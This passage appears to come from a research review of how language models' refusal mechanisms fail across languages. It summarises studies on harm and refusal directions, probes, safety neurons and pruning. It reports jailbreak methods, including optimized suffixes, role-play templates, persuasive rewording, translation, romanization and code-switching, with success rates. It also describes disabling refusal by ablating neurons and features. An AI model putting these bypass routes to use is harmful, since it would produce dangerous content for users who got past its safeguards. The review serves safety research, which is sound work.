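Their interventions are stronger evidence. They computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's message and a refusal direction at the end of the template, each as a difference between average activations. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction at its best layer made it refuse 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction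 caused far fewer refusals.

They then set up a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding a direction that makes a harmless request seem harmful should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding one that only makes negative replies more likely should leave it at "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

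The flaw in the comparison is that the two conditions differ in both the direction added and the tokens it was added to. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every input token because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect.

### Harm scores when refusal fails

The same scores show which signal is weak when the model answers a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues averaged the harm score at the end of the user's message over all layers and treated a positive average as a sign that the model registered harm. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a positive harm score. The three jailbreak rows cover techniques meant to prevent refusal and include only prompts that succeeded against the model.

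| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered without a jailbreak | 94 | 59 | 55 |
| Harmful, with an optimized string of tokens at the end | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| Harmful, inside a role-play or similar template | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| Harmful, reworded to be persuasive | 42 | 65 | 75 |
| Harmless, but refused | 0 | 22 | 8 |

Adding a string of tokens to a request almost always left the harm score positive, so the model apparently recognized the harm and answered anyway. Persuasive rewording often pushed the score below zero, so in those cases the model apparently missed the harm. Code-switching and romanization change the words of the request itself, as persuasion does, so the result for added strings may not apply to them. Both kinds of failure also occur in plain English (top row). Llama 3 and Qwen2 gave a negative harm score to over 40% of the harmful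 requests they answered.

However, a negative score doesn't prove that a model missed the harm. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, the score flagged only 32% of unsafe messages in Llama 3 and 34% in Qwen2. One likely reason is that models represent different harms differently, so a score built from one mixture of harms can miss others. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hateful and violent requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions.

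Zhao and colleagues also trained models on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm scores hardly changed, so training can alter refusal while leaving the representation of harm largely intact. Refusal training on clean English might similarly link harm to refusal for some kinds of text and not others. However, Zhao and colleagues tested only English datasets and call their result an existence proof.

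### Eighteen languages and four kinds of rewriting

In July 2026, Ifebi and colleagues extended the distinction between harm and refusal to other languages. For their benchmark, Minionese, they paired 385 harmful English requests with harmless ones of the same structure and length. They rewrote every pair in four ways for each of 18 languages, for a total of 55,440 prompts. The languages fall into four tiers by amount of training text, from English, Spanish and Chinese at the top to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese at the bottom.

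The rewritings were plain translation, repeated translation (into the language, back to English, and into the language again), a change of script, and code-switching. The change of script put most languages into Latin letters and Romance languages into Cyrillic. Code-switching translated only the words that differ between the harmful and the harmless version. If a pair read *bake a chocolate cake* and *bake a lemon cake*, only *chocolate* and *lemon* would change language. The harmful words are therefore never in English, although real speakers often keep loaded words in English.

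They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. The success rate is the share of harmful requests that drew anything other than a refusal, according to the classifier WildGuard. Some of the rates, in per cent, were:

| Rewriting | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Hindi 15, Zulu 97, Yoruba 100 | Korean 14, Swahili 95 |
| Repeated translation | Hindi 48 | Korean 51 |
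| Change to Latin letters | Chinese 97, Hindi 99, Korean 99 | Arabic 84, Korean 98, Yoruba 0 |
| Code-switching | Guaraní 46, Yoruba 82, Zulu 85 | Guaraní 42, Yoruba 62, Zulu 62 |

Plain translation succeeded more often in languages with less training text. Llama's average success rate rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% in the two lowest. Romanization had its largest effect on languages with plenty of training text and their own scripts, such as Korean and Chinese. Code-switching also succeeded more often in the lower tiers, but its success rate varied much less across tiers than plain translation's.

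Some of the romanization results are hard to accept. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so romanizing it should change little beyond its accent marks. Yet Qwen's success rate for Yoruba was 75% with plain translation and 0% with romanization. Ifebi and colleagues also report that the romanized Yoruba rate was 38 points below Qwen's English baseline, so that baseline must be 38%. But they report a rate for Russian 48 points below the baseline, which is impossible because it would be negative. A 38% baseline is also far above the 9.6% that Wang and colleagues measured for the same model in English.

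Counting every non-refusal as a success also makes the high rates uncertain. Ifebi and colleagues excluded incoherent answers, but their filter checked only language, characters and length, so answers that translated the prompt or were about the wrong subject would pass. Such answers were common in Al Ghanim and colleagues' Arabic tests but are probably rarer for everyday Hindi–English, where answers tend to be relevant.

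Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes how confused answers can also be miscounted as safe. Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model, gave confused answers to about 30% of harmful mixed-language prompts, but a test with only the labels safe and unsafe would have rated the model 96% safe. Under Minionese's rule, any confused answer that passed the filter would instead count as a successful attack.

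Code-switched prompts in the lowest tier are especially prone to this error because everything except the switched words stays in English. A model that doesn't understand the Guaraní word for *chocolate* can still give a recipe for some kind of cake. Similarly, it can follow the English part of a harmful prompt without understanding the words that carry the harm. This alone could keep success rates fairly similar across tiers.

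### Probes and the angles between them

Ifebi and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream to test whether the models detected harm. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the internal values and uses it to classify the prompt as harmful or harmless. They trained separate probes for each language and layer, tested them on held-out prompts, and reported how well they distinguished harmful from harmless prompts as an AUC.

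The probes' AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward in all but the lowest tier. For Yoruba and Zulu, it fell towards chance (0.5) in the late layers. In the tier that includes Hindi and Swahili, the probes could still identify harmful prompts under conditions where the models often answered them. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models detect the harm in this tier, but the signal is too weak to trigger refusal.

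The matched pairs make this a better test than many, because a probe can't use prompt length or sentence structure to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It could still rely on vocabulary. Each pair differs in a few words, and words that recur across the 385 pairs would let a probe separate the two groups without any general representation of harm. The researchers also trained the probes at the last template marker, where Zhao and colleagues found that models mainly represent refusal. If harmful prompts shift a model's activations slightly towards refusal, a probe there can detect the shift even when the model answers.

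A high AUC within one language doesn't show that the model represents harm as it does in English, so Ifebi and colleagues compared the probes' weights between languages. They combined the weights into a harm subspace for each language and measured the first principal angle between it and the English one:

cos θ = largest value of *u* · *v*

Here *u* is any vector of length 1 in the English subspace and *v* is any such vector in the other. The angle is 0° if the subspaces share a direction and 90° if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. The angles were 40° to 65° in the top tier, depending on the model, and 85° to 90° in the lowest. Ifebi and colleagues infer that models represent harmful content in low-resource languages in a form that barely activates the English refusal direction.

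These angles are difficult to interpret without an English-to-English baseline, and Ifebi and colleagues report none. Suppose two internal values are both 0 for every harmless prompt and 1 for every harmful one. A probe that uses only the first value and a probe that uses only the second would both classify every prompt correctly, yet their weights would be at 90° to each other. Real models have thousands of internal values at each position, and each language had only 770 prompts, so many different sets of weights can separate the groups about equally well. Two English probes trained on different halves of the prompts might be 40° apart or more. Measuring that angle would be easy and would show how much of the top tier's 40° to 65° comes from language.

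A baseline would probably not remove the increase in angle towards the lowest tier, but noisy probe weights could explain it more simply. Where a probe works poorly, its weights are mostly noise, and two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Noise could also explain why these angles are so wide when other researchers found nearly parallel refusal directions across languages. They used differences between averages, which are usually more stable than probe weights.

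Each subspace also has at most two dimensions, because Ifebi and colleagues built it from probes for only two categories of harm, labelled "all" and "unknown". They describe harmful content in weak languages as passing through a "low-rank" subspace, but their method guarantees a low rank in every language, including English.

### Which stage fails

Ifebi and colleagues classified the refusal failure for each combination of language and layer. They call a failure upstream if the harm signal is too weak to trigger refusal, downstream if the model represents the harm but something suppresses the refusal signal, and mixed if both signals are weak. Nearly all the failures were mixed. A few in the lowest tier were upstream, and none were downstream.

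They take this to mean that the refusal mechanism works whenever it receives enough input. A model that clearly represents the harm and still doesn't refuse should produce downstream failures, and they found none. In their classification, the harm and refusal signals are usually both weakened, which falls between missing the harm and seeing it without refusing. The classification also depends on cut-offs. They set the refusal threshold at 0.95 but don't report testing whether the models start to refuse near that value.

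They also compared the two signals across languages. If registering harm leads to refusal, languages with a stronger harm signal at the end of the user's message should have a stronger refusal signal at the end of the template. This was true in Qwen, with a correlation of +0.53. In Aya and Llama, languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal, with correlations of −0.79 and −0.68. Ifebi and colleagues describe the mechanism as consistent across the three models, but one mechanism doesn't easily explain a correlation that changes sign. We also wouldn't expect a strong negative correlation if the two signals were independent.

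They argue that the harm representation itself collapses for the lowest tier, because harmful and harmless prompts barely differ along the main refusal direction. But the difference would also be small if the model represented harm along a different direction that didn't influence refusal. Their probes for Yoruba and Zulu fell to chance accuracy only in late layers, so earlier layers may have held information about harm that later layers lost.

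All the probe, angle and correlation results come from plain translations, but Ifebi and colleagues also propose separate mechanisms for romanization and code-switching. They propose that romanization destroys the harm representation before it can trigger refusal, and that code-switching disrupts "language-identification routing", meaning whatever internal process handles text according to its language. They infer both mechanisms from the pattern of success rates. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and leave a direct test of the code-switching idea to future work. Running the same probes on the romanized and code-switched prompts they already had would be a first step.

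### Adding the signal that is missing

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, published a month before Minionese, provides causal evidence, again from translated prompts. Across Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, refusal of harmful requests averaged 87.9% in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The researchers computed a single direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored prompts in the other languages along it. AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages tested, including some cases where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests.

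Prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall. A uniform drop doesn't affect AUC, because harmful prompts still score above harmless ones, but fewer harmful prompts reach the range associated with refusal. To correct for this, the researchers trained a classifier on the model's internal values, using data from the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. They added the direction when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and removed it otherwise. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%.

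Refusals of harmless prompts barely increased, so the gain can't be explained by a general increase in refusals, as it might be in experiments that add a refusal direction to every prompt. The model's activations evidently contained information that could support selective refusal. But it was the classifier, using labelled examples, that separated the prompts to refuse from the rest, which the model had failed to do.

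In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had labelled harmful but that Qwen answered even with the direction added. This was clearest in Amharic, where the classifier identified 84% of the harmful prompts, but Qwen still answered 52% of all harmful prompts with the direction added.

The researchers call their direction a harmfulness direction, but they computed it at the final token, the same way others compute the refusal direction. If Zhao and colleagues are right about what that position represents, the high AUC shows that harmful prompts still push the model towards refusal, but too weakly to make it refuse. In that case, something earlier in the model must distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the researchers didn't measure how well it does so.

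### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The contrast between prompts in that study was also an easy one. Its harmful prompts are overt, and its harmless ones are ordinary instructions on other subjects, so a classifier could succeed by detecting topic or style. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages, once with an easy contrast of this kind and once with XSTest. XSTest contains harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill the lights in a room. The AUC values were:

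| Language | Qwen2.5 7B: easy | Qwen2.5 7B: hard | Aya Expanse 8B: easy | Aya Expanse 8B: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

With the easy contrast, the English probe worked almost perfectly even in Swahili and Amharic. So an English probe can work in another language even when the angle between the two languages' probe weights is wide. With the hard contrast, the probe lost much of its accuracy in the three low-resource languages and was close to chance in Amharic. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself weakens in these languages. If so, a model might detect a dangerous-sounding topic without detecting whether the request is harmful.

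Balani and Panda's hard condition changes the harmless prompts, but it also takes the harmful ones from a different dataset. Translation is also a problem because XSTest depends on English double meanings. A machine may translate *kill the lights* literally, producing a phrase that is odd or menacing in Amharic. They checked the translations by translating them back into English, but a literal translation of *kill* would come back as *kill* and pass the check.

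They also tested whether fragmentation could explain the loss. Languages that took more tokens per English word tended to lose more AUC, with correlations of 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya. With only nine languages, they couldn't separate this from the effect of scarce training text. Hindi is a clear exception. Qwen's tokenizer used 5.3 tokens per English word for Hindi and 5.2 for Amharic, but AUC fell by only 0.07 in Hindi and by 0.42 in Amharic. Evidently, the number of tokens alone doesn't determine how well a model represents harm.

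### What native speakers found in the answers

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, worked with native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, who corrected machine translations of harmful questions and wrote versions adapted to local culture. For each language, they computed a direction from harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much of the English direction it retained:

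retained share = (English direction · other direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction)

A language whose harmful prompts move half as far along the English direction would score 50%. On the directly translated questions, Swahili scored 27% on Llama. Every other combination of language and model, across Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5, scored below 10%. Several scores were negative, including Swahili's on Qwen2.5.

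A low share can coexist with a high AUC, because even a small shift separates two groups if the prompts within each group vary little. That doesn't explain a negative share, which means that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. The earlier study found that harmful Swahili prompts scored well above harmless ones on Qwen2.5. The two teams used different prompts and slightly different directions, so such results may depend heavily on which harms researchers include.

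Oppong and colleagues argue that the models encode the harmful concepts but that this encoding does not trigger refusal. They cite cosine similarities of at least 0.95 between the directions for translated and culturally adapted questions. This is weak evidence that the models understand the harm, because the paired questions share much of their wording and the researchers subtracted the same harmless average from both. The directions could therefore be similar even if the models encoded little more than the questions' topic.

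Native speakers found that the models' answers often repeated themselves or copied the prompt. AfriqueQwen, another model in the study, inserted Bible verses into Twi answers, and Qwen2.5 produced corrupted Amharic script. Mistral, however, gave a fluent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request, which shows that a model can understand a request in a low-resource language and still fail to refuse it.

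## Neurons, features and weights that carry refusal across languages

Languages can share a refusal direction without sharing the parts of the model that produce it. In four studies from 2026, researchers searched for those parts by switching off, strengthening or retraining small sets of neurons, features and weights, then measuring how the answers changed in up to 12 languages. They used translated requests. None tested code-switched sentences or romanized text, though one team put English instructions next to requests in other languages.

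### Safety neurons that languages share

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched the attention layers of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. By "neuron" they mean one row or column of an attention weight matrix. They scored each neuron by switching it off and measuring how far the model's output vector moved:

importance = average over prompts of ‖output − output with the neuron off‖

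For each language, they scored the neurons once on 802 harmful requests with refusals and once on 1,000 harmless requests with ordinary answers, and listed the top 3% in each layer each time. They then removed the neurons on the harmless list from the harmful list. The lists overlapped by more than 90%, so less than 0.3% of all neurons remained. These are the language's safety neurons, and the ones it has in common with English are its shared safety neurons.

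The team then switched neurons off and had GPT-4o judge the answers to MultiJail and to AdvBench-x, a translated version of AdvBench. The success rate is the share of answers that carried out the harmful request. The middle columns of the table average over all the languages tested, and the last three leave out English (all in per cent):

| Model and test set | All languages: normal | Random neurons off | All safety neurons off | Without English: normal | Random neurons off | Shared safety neurons off |
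|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 15.6 | 15.4 | 41.5 | 18.1 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 19.9 | 22.5 | 52.4 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 30.2 | 31.5 | 67.0 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 31.5 | 34.3 | 67.5 | 35.1 | 36.5 | 40.7 |

Switching off random neurons barely changed the results, so the safety neurons seem to contribute to refusal. But the comparison favors that conclusion, because the safety neurons come from the 3% with the most influence on the output and most random neurons don't. Equally influential neurons from the harmless list would have been a fairer control.

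Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal outside English depends heavily on the shared neurons. They describe switching these off as about as damaging as switching off all the safety neurons. In their figures, however, switching off the shared neurons has an effect of 6 to 12 points, compared with 26 to 37 for all the safety neurons. Safety neurons that a language doesn't share with English may matter at least as much as the shared ones.

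### Training only the English safety neurons

The same team tried to strengthen refusal by training the English safety neurons and freezing the rest of the model. The training data were the 802 English requests with their refusals, plus translations of both. The table shows success rates on MultiJail, averaged over English and six other languages, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | English safety neurons | Random neurons | Whole model | English safety neurons, English data only |
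|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.9 | 8.8 | 19.5 | 9.3 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 2.2 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 11.0 |

The choice of neurons mattered most on Qwen3, where training random ones had almost no effect. On Llama, training random neurons gave nearly two-thirds of the improvement. Results like these show that the English safety neurons are a good place to add refusal, but not that they caused the original failures.

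The improvement also extended to languages missing from the training data. When Zhang and colleagues left out Bengali, the success rate of Bengali attacks on Llama still fell from about 70% to between 13% and 15% on the two test sets.

The reported sizes of the trained set are inconsistent. The trained neurons made up 0.51% to 0.57% of all the parameters, but under 0.3% of the attention neurons should be a far smaller share, because attention layers hold only a minority of a model's parameters. The researchers may have trained a larger set than the one they describe.

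Training the whole model cut Gemma's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 79 to 13, while training only the safety neurons left it at 79. But the paper gives no refusal rates for harmless prompts, only a few examples, such as a request for a "chocolate bomb" dessert that the trained model answered. Some of the lower attack success rates could therefore come from the model refusing more prompts of all kinds.

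### Safety pathways

Miao, Qiu and colleagues extended this work from single neurons to the links between them in *Who Bridges Safety?* (August 2026). They studied neurons in the feed-forward networks instead of the attention layers. They chose safety neurons in a similar way, then linked a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next if the two were active together more consistently on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They also linked two neurons if changing the first one's activity changed the second's. They call a set of such links a safety pathway.

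Setting the neurons on the pathways to their average activity on harmless prompts raised the attack success rate on non-English AdvBench-x prompts from 31% to 60% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 33% to 83% in Qwen3 8B. Doing the same to random pathways changed the rate by less than 3 points. Changing only the pathways shared with English raised it to 53% in Llama and 92% in Qwen3.

The shared part therefore accounts for most of the effect in the feed-forward networks, but not in the attention layers. The paper doesn't explain why the shared pathways had a larger effect in Qwen3 than the full set that contains them. The test changes whole neurons, so it can't show that the links between them matter.

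### When English data is not enough

Both teams tested whether training on English refusals alone improves refusal in other languages. On MultiJail, Miao and colleagues lowered the attack success rate on Gemma 2 9B from 12.3% to 3.9% with English data, close to the 2.3% they reached with data in all the languages. On Qwen3 8B, the rate was 23.4% after training on English data and 8.3% after training on all the languages. English data probably hardly changed Qwen3's rate, which appears to have started at 22.8%. The paper lists a starting rate of 15.2%, which would mean that English data made the model less safe, but the starting figures for the two test sets appear to be swapped.

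Miao and colleagues conclude that English data contains useful safety knowledge but doesn't transfer reliably. The comparison with the earlier study supports this conclusion, since English data more than doubled Gemma's success rate in that study.

They also offer a mathematical reason. Let the loss be a measure of how unlikely the model finds the refusals in the training data. One small training step on the English safety pathway then changes the loss for another language by approximately

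−η (*g*ₑ · *g*ₗ + α |*g*ₗ|²)

Here *g*ₑ and *g*ₗ are the gradients of the English loss and the other language's loss over the shared weights, η is the step size, and α is the weight given to the other language's data. With English data alone, α is zero, so the result depends on whether the two gradients point the same way.

Suppose *g*ₑ = (3, 1) and *g*ₗ = (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so English training slightly raises the other language's loss and makes refusal in that language less likely. Adding data in that language with α = 1 contributes |*g*ₗ|² = 5, which brings the total to 4, so the loss falls. English and another language can therefore share neurons for refusal without English training improving refusal in the other language.

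Miao and colleagues also measured how often the models refused harmless prompts. After training with all the languages, refusal on XSTest fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. On ordinary exam questions in several languages, refusal stayed below 0.6%. The training did not make the models refuse more of everything, as happened to some models when Li and colleagues retrained them on broken-up words. But XSTest is in English, and Miao and colleagues don't mention translating it, so we don't know how often the trained models refuse harmless but alarming questions in Bengali or Swahili.

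### How sparse autoencoders work

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to avoid this by rewriting a residual-stream vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It works in two steps:

features: *h* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

reconstruction: *x̂* = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. During training, the autoencoder learns to make *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while keeping nearly all the entries of *h* at zero. Each entry of *h* is a feature, and the matching column of *W*₂ is the direction that the feature adds to *x̂* when active.

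A vector from a Hindi question about tea might be the sum of 3 times a direction for Hindi text, 2 times one for hot drinks, and 1 times one for questions. To ablate the Hindi feature, a researcher sets the 3 to zero and recomputes the sum. Researchers choose names like "hot drinks" by interpreting what activates a feature, so the names can be wrong.

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) trained autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each Llama autoencoder represents a vector of 4,096 numbers using 32,768 features, of which about 70 are active at a time. The reconstructions captured 78% of the variance in Llama's vectors and 87% in Qwen's, so the features leave out some of what the models represent.

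### The overlap between safety and language

The study, published in August, also covers Gemma 2 9B. Upadhyaya and Sikdar translated ethically doubtful questions about technology from English into Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Russian and Vietnamese. Three other language models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers then scored every feature by its activity at the last token of the prompt:

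score = mutual information between feature and label × sign of (average before harmful answers − average before harmless answers)

Mutual information measures how much can be learned about the label from the feature's value, and is zero if nothing can. In each language and layer, the five features with the highest scores are the "harm features", and the five with the lowest are the "harmless features". A harm feature differs from the harmfulness direction because it predicts that the *answer* will be harmful, which doesn't necessarily show that the model has recognized a harmful request. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found five language features in the same way, using the prompt's language as the label.

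The overlap measure compares the directions that the features add to the residual stream. It takes each harm feature's highest cosine similarity with any of the five language features, then averages the results. In late layers, where the harm and harmless features were most informative, the overlap averaged 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only about 0.1 in Gemma. The peak was 0.57, for Hindi in Qwen.

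Llama and Qwen thus seem to represent the language of a prompt partly along the same directions that predict whether they will answer harmfully. If so, a code-switched prompt could change the chance of a harmful answer just by changing the language signal. Upadhyaya and Sikdar did not test code-switched prompts, which could check this directly.

Gemma's low overlap may come from the autoencoders rather than the model. The autoencoders used for Gemma were publicly available ones with a different design and a smaller dictionary, and they were trained on the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained.

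English safety features had the least in common with those of other languages in all three models. This seems to conflict with the nearly parallel refusal directions Wang and colleagues found across 14 languages. Both results could be right, because a refusal direction combines the effects of many features, and this comparison uses only the top five in each language.

### What changing the features did

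Upadhyaya and Sikdar ablated the five Hindi harm features at the layer where they were most informative, for the first 100 tokens of each answer. The overlap column gives the cosine similarity with language features, and the other figures are percentages of answers:

| Model | Overlap | Harmful before | Harmful after | Fully fluent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 27.2 | 8.2 | 76.1 |
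| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 50.9 | 19.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.04 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 95.4 |

The share of text in Hindi also fell substantially in Llama and Qwen, but not in Gemma. Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that overlap predicts the side effects of an intervention. Gemma's results fit that conclusion, but ablation also removed far fewer harmful answers in Gemma. A weaker intervention would have milder side effects regardless of overlap.

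The judges' instructions counted incoherent answers as safe, so incoherence could account for part of the drop in harmful answers. In Llama, 24% of answers were less than fully fluent after the ablation, which is more than the 19-point drop in harmful answers. In Qwen, 21% were less than fully fluent and the drop was 31 points, so at least 10 points must have another cause. The paper reports no comparison with ablating random features.

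Strengthening the harm features gives better causal evidence. In Gemma, it raised the rate of harmful answers in Arabic from 4.7% to 8.8%. Damaged text can't explain this increase, because the judges count such text as safe.

A further test on Qwen shows that the features' overlap with language identity matters. When the researchers removed the harmless features from Vietnamese answers and replaced the harm features with Chinese ones, the share of text in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. That share fell by only about 1 point when they repeated the test with features that overlapped little with language identity.

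The effect on safety is harder to explain. Removing harmless features and adding harm features should make harmful answers more common, but their rate fell from 19.6% to 15.6% in the first version and to 17.2% in the second. The labels may not describe what these features do at that layer, or Chinese harm features may not work as harm features in Vietnamese.

A small experiment described in a forum post suggests that feature labels can fail to carry over from English to other languages. It tested Gemma 2 2B on 200 prompts translated into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. One feature that predicted refusal in English predicted the absence of refusal in Japanese. Most of the dozens of features linked to refusal in English were not linked to it in the other languages.

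This is weak evidence. Of about 16,000 features, the experiment used those that passed a significance test in English, so many may have passed by chance and would have failed on new English prompts too. The judge also received only the first 30 tokens of each answer, so it may have missed Japanese refusals that open politely. The experiment measured correlations and did not change any features.

### Weights that produce harmful answers

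Refusal is only half of what decides whether a harmful answer appears, since the model must also be able to write one. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the individual weights that this ability depends on, in Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They scored each weight *w* as

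score = *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* measures how unlikely the model finds a given harmful answer. Setting *w* to zero changes *L* by roughly minus the score. If *w* is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, and removing the weight raises *L* by about 0.1. A negative score therefore marks a weight that helps to produce the answer.

Orgad and colleagues calculated the scores from 412 harmful English requests and answers. They then set the top-ranked weights to zero, except those that mattered most for harmless tasks. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in Llama. Harmful answers became much rarer, even in models whose refusal the researchers had also disabled. Those models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead. Pruning random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

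The pruned models could usually still identify harmful requests and explain the harm, so writing harmful answers seems to be partly separate from recognizing harm. But pruning also affected recognition, raising the share of harmless requests that Llama labelled as harmful from 2% to 32%.

Refusal and harmful writing are also distributed differently across the layers. Pruning refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers disabled refusal as effectively as pruning them throughout the model. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers had its full effect only over ranges of at least half the model's layers.

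In the multilingual test, the researchers translated harmful requests into nine languages, from Chinese and Italian to Swahili and Javanese. In a second version, they added an English jailbreak instruction to each request. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific they were. The averages over the nine languages and English were:

| Model | Request only: before pruning | Request only: after | With English instruction: before pruning | With English instruction: after |
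|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.085 | 0.005 | 0.238 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.064 | 0.011 | 0.150 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.066 | 0.017 | 0.337 | 0.002 |

Weights that the team found with English examples therefore affect harmful answers in all nine other languages. This is strong evidence that harmful answers in different languages depend on shared parts of the model, but it doesn't show how the pruning works in each language. The models could still refuse in this test, and pruning makes them more likely to, so extra refusals could have lowered the scores. Pruned Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The general-ability tests were in English, so an unmeasured loss of ability in Bengali or Swahili could also have lowered the scores.

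The version with an English instruction comes closest to a mixed-language prompt. Before pruning, both Qwen models scored lower on average in the nine other languages than in English when the instruction was absent. With the instruction, they scored much higher in those languages than in English, at 0.16 compared with 0.04 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.36 compared with 0.17 for the larger one. Llama did not show this reversal.

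In the Qwen models, an English instruction combined with a request in another language drew more harmful answers than either an all-English prompt or the translated request alone. This fits the possibility, raised by the comprehension tests, that English words clarify a task without fully restoring refusal. But the instruction was designed to defeat refusal, so the result may not apply to ordinary code-switching. Orgad and colleagues did not examine the refusal signal in these runs.
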